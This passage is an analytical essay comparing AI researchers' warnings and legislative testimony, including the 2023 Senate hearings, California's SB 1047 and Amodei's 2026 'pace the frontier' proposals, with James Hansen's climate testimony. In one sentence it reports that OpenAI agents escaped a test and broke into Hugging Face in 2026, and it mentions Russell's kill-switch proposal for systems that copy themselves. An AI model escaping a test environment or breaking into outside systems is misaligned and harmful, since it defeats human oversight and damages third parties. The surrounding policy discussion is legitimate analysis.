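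This method ranks messages well but cannot show whether any of them works. One theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people to contact their representatives, and participants only chose between sentences on a screen. All four researchers work for organisations that run campaigns or try to influence policy, which gives them practical experience but also an interest in the result. Still, the finding is unlikely to be wishful thinking, because it is unwelcome to people who share their concern about extinction.

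Hoes and Gilardi's participants did become more concerned about existential harm after reading the headlines. The two studies are compatible, because a warning may influence people who have just read it, while most of the public never reads it or soon forgets it, as happened with the climate scientists' leaked emails. Becoming more concerned is also a smaller step than writing to a politician.

Public support for regulating AI is high, but it is hard to attribute this to the researchers' statements. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its call for a prohibition, 73% of Americans wanted robust regulation of AI, and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", a figure he seems to have inferred from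 the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development. However, someone can reject the status quo and still want superintelligence soon. A single poll also can't show whether the statements changed anyone's mind. People can favour regulation without caring much about it. In five countries that Trippenbach and colleagues discuss, the public ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

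The statements may have had more influence on officials. *Big bang, low bar* reports that people in the White House and Downing Street had discussed extinction risk by the time Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023. Some of the signatories testified to legislatures. But ChatGPT had made AI a political subject before anyone signed the statements, so the timing does not show how much the statements contributed.

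### Whether signing costs a researcher credibility

No known experiment has tested whether signing an extinction-risk statement lowers the credibility of the AI researcher who signs it or of AI researchers in general. Hoes and Gilardi varied what people read about AI and then asked them about AI, not about the scientists who issue the warnings.

The climate experiments are an uncertain guide, because Americans already trust AI scientists less than climate scientists. In the polling that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Some of the 42% might respect a developer who admits that the product is dangerous, but others might ask why the developer still works on it.

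An experiment could separate these reactions. Participants would read a short biography of an AI researcher who works for either a university or a company and who has signed nothing, the one-sentence statement, or the call for a prohibition. They would then rate both the researcher and the field. Ruling out a loss of 0.1 requires 770 people per group, so the six groups would need 4,620 participants, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third study.

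## AI researchers as witnesses before legislatures

Legislators usually want to know which law to pass, so a researcher who testifies has to answer questions about details that a signer of an open letter can leave to others. James Hansen recommended no law in his 1988 testimony, but the AI researchers and company heads who testified in 2023 all asked for new rules. A year later, some of the best-known people in the field campaigned on opposite sides of a California bill.

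### Two Senate hearings in 2023

A subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held both hearings. On 16 May it heard Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry. On 25 July it heard Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the professors Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

| Witness | Main warning | Evidence | Main request |
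|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | AI could go "quite wrong" | OpenAI's own testing | An agency to license the most capable models; independent audits |
| Montgomery | The danger depends on the use | IBM's work with business customers | Strict rules for high-risk uses |
| Marcus | Companies are releasing unreliable systems | Cases of chatbots inventing facts or giving harmful advice | Safety review before wide release; an agency that can recall products |
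| Amodei | AI could soon help many more people carry out biological attacks | A six-month study with biosecurity experts | Safety tests before release; control of the chip supply |
| Bengio | Human-level AI could be five years away | Progress faster than he had expected | Licences, audits and much more safety research |
| Russell | People could lose control of machines more capable than themselves | A decade of research on control | Licences, a national agency and compulsory shutdown |

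Altman began his written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), with the "tremendous possibilities" of safe AI. At the hearing, he told a senator that he had no equity in OpenAI, according to the rush transcript (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). This addressed the suspicion of personal greed, but OpenAI would still have been among the first companies to get the licences he was asking for.

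Marcus was the only one of the six who relied mainly on things that had already gone wrong. His cases showed that chatbots can fail badly but not how often they do.

Amodei made the most specific forecast. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of the July hearing, he said that some steps in making a biological weapon involve knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had found that AI tools could already supply some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he said there was a "substantial risk" that AI would be able to fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years.

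The senators had to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had briefed government officials, and Amodei said that all of them found the results disquieting, but he could not reasonably disclose the missing steps in a public hearing. Phil Jones had much weaker reasons for withholding climate data, but an outsider who wants to check the claim is in a similar position in both cases.

The forecast is also hard to prove right or wrong, because a substantial risk may never materialize. The closest thing to a test came in May 2025, when Anthropic released a model with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The release fell within the period Amodei gave, but the safeguards were a precaution by his own company and don't show that an attack had become easier.

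Bengio told the senators that he and many other leading researchers used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it could come within "a few years or decades". In the summary of *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he wrote that these researchers included "us three", meaning himself, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award. At the hearing he said only "including myself". The difference matters because LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was already the best-known sceptic about extinction risk, and a researcher can shorten his estimate of when powerful AI will arrive without thinking that it will be dangerous.

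Russell valued the benefits of AI at no less than $14 quadrillion. He gave no comparable figure for the dangers, but argued that because engineers train language models to imitate people, the models probably absorb human goals, and nobody knows which ones. He asked for a "kill switch" that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which probably would have sounded like science fiction to some of the senators in 2023.

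In their opening statements, the three July witnesses conveyed urgency with dates. None of them gave a probability of disaster, whereas Hansen had given one for the warming.

### How the claims changed in the room

Newspapers garbled what Hansen said, and in 2023 senators garbled some of what AI witnesses had said. At the May hearing Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind. Altman had meant extinction, but he replied about jobs and did not correct him. When Marcus later pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman gave the vague answer that it was causing "significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction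 risk.

Blumenthal had read the written testimony before the July hearing. In his opening remarks, he said that a number of the witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less. Amodei's estimate was two to three years, and he had described a risk that AI *could* help an attacker, whereas Blumenthal spoke of when "we see" the danger. Even Bengio overstated Altman's words, quoting him as saying that AI could go "terribly wrong".

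These changes are small, but they all happened in the same subcommittee within ten weeks. Altman's silence is harder to excuse than Blumenthal's guess, because a witness is the only person in the room who can correct a senator who has misunderstood him.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which contained weaker versions of several of these requests. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) gives cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as examples. The state could have sued developers who failed to take reasonable care.

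Hinton and Bengio backed California's SB 1047, as Engadget reported in *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Russell also backed it, and all three signed a joint letter calling it the bare minimum. Three other equally prominent researchers opposed the bill, for different reasons.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had built one of the field's most important image collections, argued that if developers might be liable for what strangers did with their models, companies would stop publishing models that anyone can download and alter, which universities depend on. Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, thought the bill was wrong to regulate models rather than their uses. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and said he would regulate the blender and the bomb rather than the motor. LeCun rejected the bill's premise,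 calling existential risk an illusion that a few think tanks had promoted and most researchers dismissed.

LeCun's claim about his colleagues does not fit the survey by Grace et al., in which half the researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or more. Li's objection was stronger, and legislators partly addressed it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the final bill limited the shutdown requirement to models that companies directly controlled. But a developer could still have faced a lawsuit over an altered copy.

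Ng's argument works for motors, whose makers can list most of their uses, but less well for a chatbot, since the same product that helps one customer with homework could help another with a pathogen.

Commercial interests were easier to find among the opponents. LeCun worked for Meta, which publishes its models, Ng ran an investment fund for AI companies, and Li had just founded a company. Bengio and Russell were professors, and Hinton had left Google. If funding is a reason to discount warnings, it is also a reason to discount reassurances.

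Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large system's most basic functions. Both objections were to regulating models by their size instead of their use, which is close to what Montgomery had told the Senate and what Ng had argued.

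After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom named Li among the experts who would help the state write a replacement. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which gave the researchers who had supported SB 1047 part of what they wanted. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it does not require outside audits.

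### From safety to competition, and back

By 2025 Congress was asking different questions. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, titled "Winning the AI Race", Senator Ted Cruz asked Sam Altman how harmful it would be to require government approval of AI systems in advance, as Cruz said Europe did. Altman answered that it would be disastrous. Two years earlier he had asked for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences. These views are compatible if he wanted licences for only a handful of systems. But each time he gave roughly the answer that suited the hearing, so it is hard to tell from his testimony what he would support.

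Britain and the European Union have also enlisted researchers outside hearings. After its 2023 summit on AI safety, Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio led the team of about 100 experts. The first full report, published in January 2025, set out the evidence on risks but recommended no policies. Bengio also helped lead the drafting of a code of practice to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. He has therefore been an issue advocate in Washington and something like a science arbiter in the report, which suggests that Pielke's roles apply better to tasks than to people.

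### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

In 2026 company heads took their case to lawmakers largely through essays. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on 12 September for slower progress in AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up. He followed it on 30 November with the outline of a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause in development as both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the five measures Amodei wants, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

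- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, and could block both their release and their further training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, much as supervisors do in banks.
- Companies would wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
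- Companies could not train or release models above set levels of ability without matching gains in safety.

The fourth measure is new, and some arithmetic explains it. Suppose a company needs each model to build its successor, the first successor takes 120 days, and every later one takes half as long as the one before. The times are 120, 60, 30, 15 days and so on, and however many models follow, their total never reaches

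120 × 2 = 240 days.

In theory, unlimited progress would fit into eight months. If the company had to wait 60 days before using each new model to help build the next, it could build only about six a year, however fast the models became. The wait would prevent this runaway case. It would slow real development less than the calculation suggests, because development would hit other limits long before progress became unlimited, and older models could continue the work during the wait.

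Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. For Anthropic, he announced a 14-day wait, the Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A 14-day wait allows 26 models a year. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which is a larger sacrifice than the 14-day wait because rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Its shares rose about 8% that morning, so investors do not seem to have been alarmed, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

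### Sacks and "regulatory capture"

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. He argued that compliance is a fixed cost that large laboratories can absorb, and that it "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

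The point about fixed costs is sound. If evaluators and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on them, while one with $50 million spends 40%. But the second company would not have to pay if the law covered only frontier models, as Amodei proposes, so Sacks's example of small custom models doesn't apply. His argument applies better to a rising competitor, which would have to pay the full cost just as it began to catch up. Even then, a company that can afford to train a frontier model has already spent far more than that on computing.

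Newsom objected to SB 1047 when he vetoed it because it left out small models, while Sacks objects to rules that would burden them. A law is therefore open to one of these objections whether or not it exempts small models.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks prefers to rely on product liability. Companies would pay for the harm they cause, and nobody would need a government's approval. Amodei wants both liability and safety laws, and in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that liability alone is not enough but that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei's argument is stronger for disasters. Nobody could sue after an extinction, and a company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so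 the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

People who want strict regulation also worry about regulatory capture. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly when the terms come from the head of the leading company. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is necessary, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

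Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that the draft would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed, and that an Anthropic official later retreated from parts of it. Anthropic replied that it opposes overriding the states unless Congress passes rigorous federal rules. By the end of November, Amodei was writing that states should be free to go further in most areas.

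### Hansen and the AI witnesses compared

| | Hansen in 1988 | AI witnesses in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Measured temperatures | Forecasts, company tests and individual cases |
| Can outsiders check it? | Yes, from weather records | Only in part |
| Employer | A government agency | Universities, IBM and companies the witnesses ran |
| Policy requested | None | Licences, audits, tests and new agencies |
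| Colleagues' objection | Too certain | Danger exaggerated, or wrong remedy |

The first row slightly exaggerates the contrast. Hansen also made forecasts, using a model his colleagues distrusted, and his 99% confidence applied only to the warming that thermometers had already recorded. The AI witnesses had no comparable measurements in 2023, but they have more data now. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so Amodei's speed limit responds to a measured acceleration. How that acceleration might lead to a loss of control is still disputed.

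Hansen's employer tried to soften his 1989 testimony to Congress, and the testimony was more believable because he took a risk by giving it. Nobody else edits Amodei's testimony. At the July hearing, Senator Josh Hawley used most of his first round of questions to ask about Google's stake in Anthropic, which he put at $300 million and at least a tenth of the company. He said he appreciated Amodei's commitments but that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology. Hawley asked the two professors nothing in that round. Bengio later defended academics as "not perfect" but a good yardstick, because many have no commercial ties and all have reputations to protect.

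The AI witnesses were openly issue advocates, as the senators had invited them to be. Blumenthal opened the July hearing by saying that he wanted to use it to "write real laws", and a witness who only reported findings, as Hansen did, would have been of little use to him. Hansen's hearing also left room for discussing policy, but he left policy to the senators.

The level of agreement within each field is the hardest thing to compare. Hansen's colleagues mostly objected to his certainty rather than to the idea of greenhouse warming, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether the danger exists at all. The three winners of one Turing Award split two to one over SB 1047, but that dispute was about a law as well as a risk. Its closest counterpart in Hansen's life is his later dispute with Paul Krugman over carbon taxes and tradable permits, when both men accepted the science.

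### Where the comparison misleads

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a longtime climate campaigner, finds many similarities between the two movements but also lists differences. Billions of people and businesses emit greenhouse gases, while a handful of companies build the most powerful AI. Some people say AI will cure cancer, which nobody claimed about fossil fuels. Climate scientists also spent years building a consensus that reassured policymakers, which AI researchers have not done and may not have time to do.

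Because few companies build the newest AI systems, a law restricting them should be easier to enforce, but the people who know most about those systems usually work for those companies. Climate scientists did not have this problem because they could study the atmosphere without working for the companies that climate laws would restrict.

For heads of AI companies, a closer comparison than Hansen may be the head of an oil company who asks for a carbon tax. ExxonMobil said for years that it supported such a tax, but in 2021 Greenpeace secretly filmed one of the company's lobbyists describing it as a talking point that would never become law. The company disowned the remark. A company risks little by asking for a law that has no chance of passing, so its response to a bill that might pass is more revealing. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that Congress and not a state should regulate frontier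 AI, which is at least consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

For Bengio and Russell, who had no product to protect, Hansen remains a fair comparison on this point.

### Influence on lawmakers, and the public's trust

There is direct evidence that witnesses influenced what senators wrote. Blumenthal told the July hearing that, "based on that feedback" from earlier panels, he and Hawley had introduced a bill denying AI companies the legal shield that protects social media. In September 2023 the two senators published a framework that included licences and audits. Neither the bill nor the framework became law. Hawley had predicted as much, saying he saw "a lot of talk" about large technology companies in the Senate and no movement.

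In the autumn of 2026, seventeen days after Amodei's first essay, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Amodei says the accord encouraged steps like the embedded evaluators he had proposed. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium and said that safety was the companies' responsibility. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found no agreed plan among legislators, and eleven weeks after the first essay VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws. Bills quickly followed Hansen's testimony too, but the treaty that came after them set no binding limits on American emissions. Witnesses in both fields seem to have influenced the content of proposals more than their passage.

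Some lawmakers now say the warnings have backfired. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, complained to Amodei of "panic-inducing commentary", Curi reports, and Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said that "you cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe." Both were talking about company heads, so neither remark shows that politicians have lost trust in academics, who have asked for some of the same laws.

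The hearings' effect on public trust in AI scientists is unknown. Blumenthal said that people in Connecticut kept using the word "scary" after the May hearing, but people can fear a technology and still trust the scientists who warn about it. Most polls also measure attitudes toward AI rather than toward the scientists. A majority of Americans now consider AI bad for society, and in a survey by Anthropic that *Notes from the other existential risk* cites, 64% worried about losing jobs and 27% about AI escaping human control. People who give these answers may trust Bengio completely or may never have heard of him. Walter and colleagues did ask Americans about AI scientists, but they started in February 2024, after both Senate hearings, so there is no earlier rating to compare with theirs.
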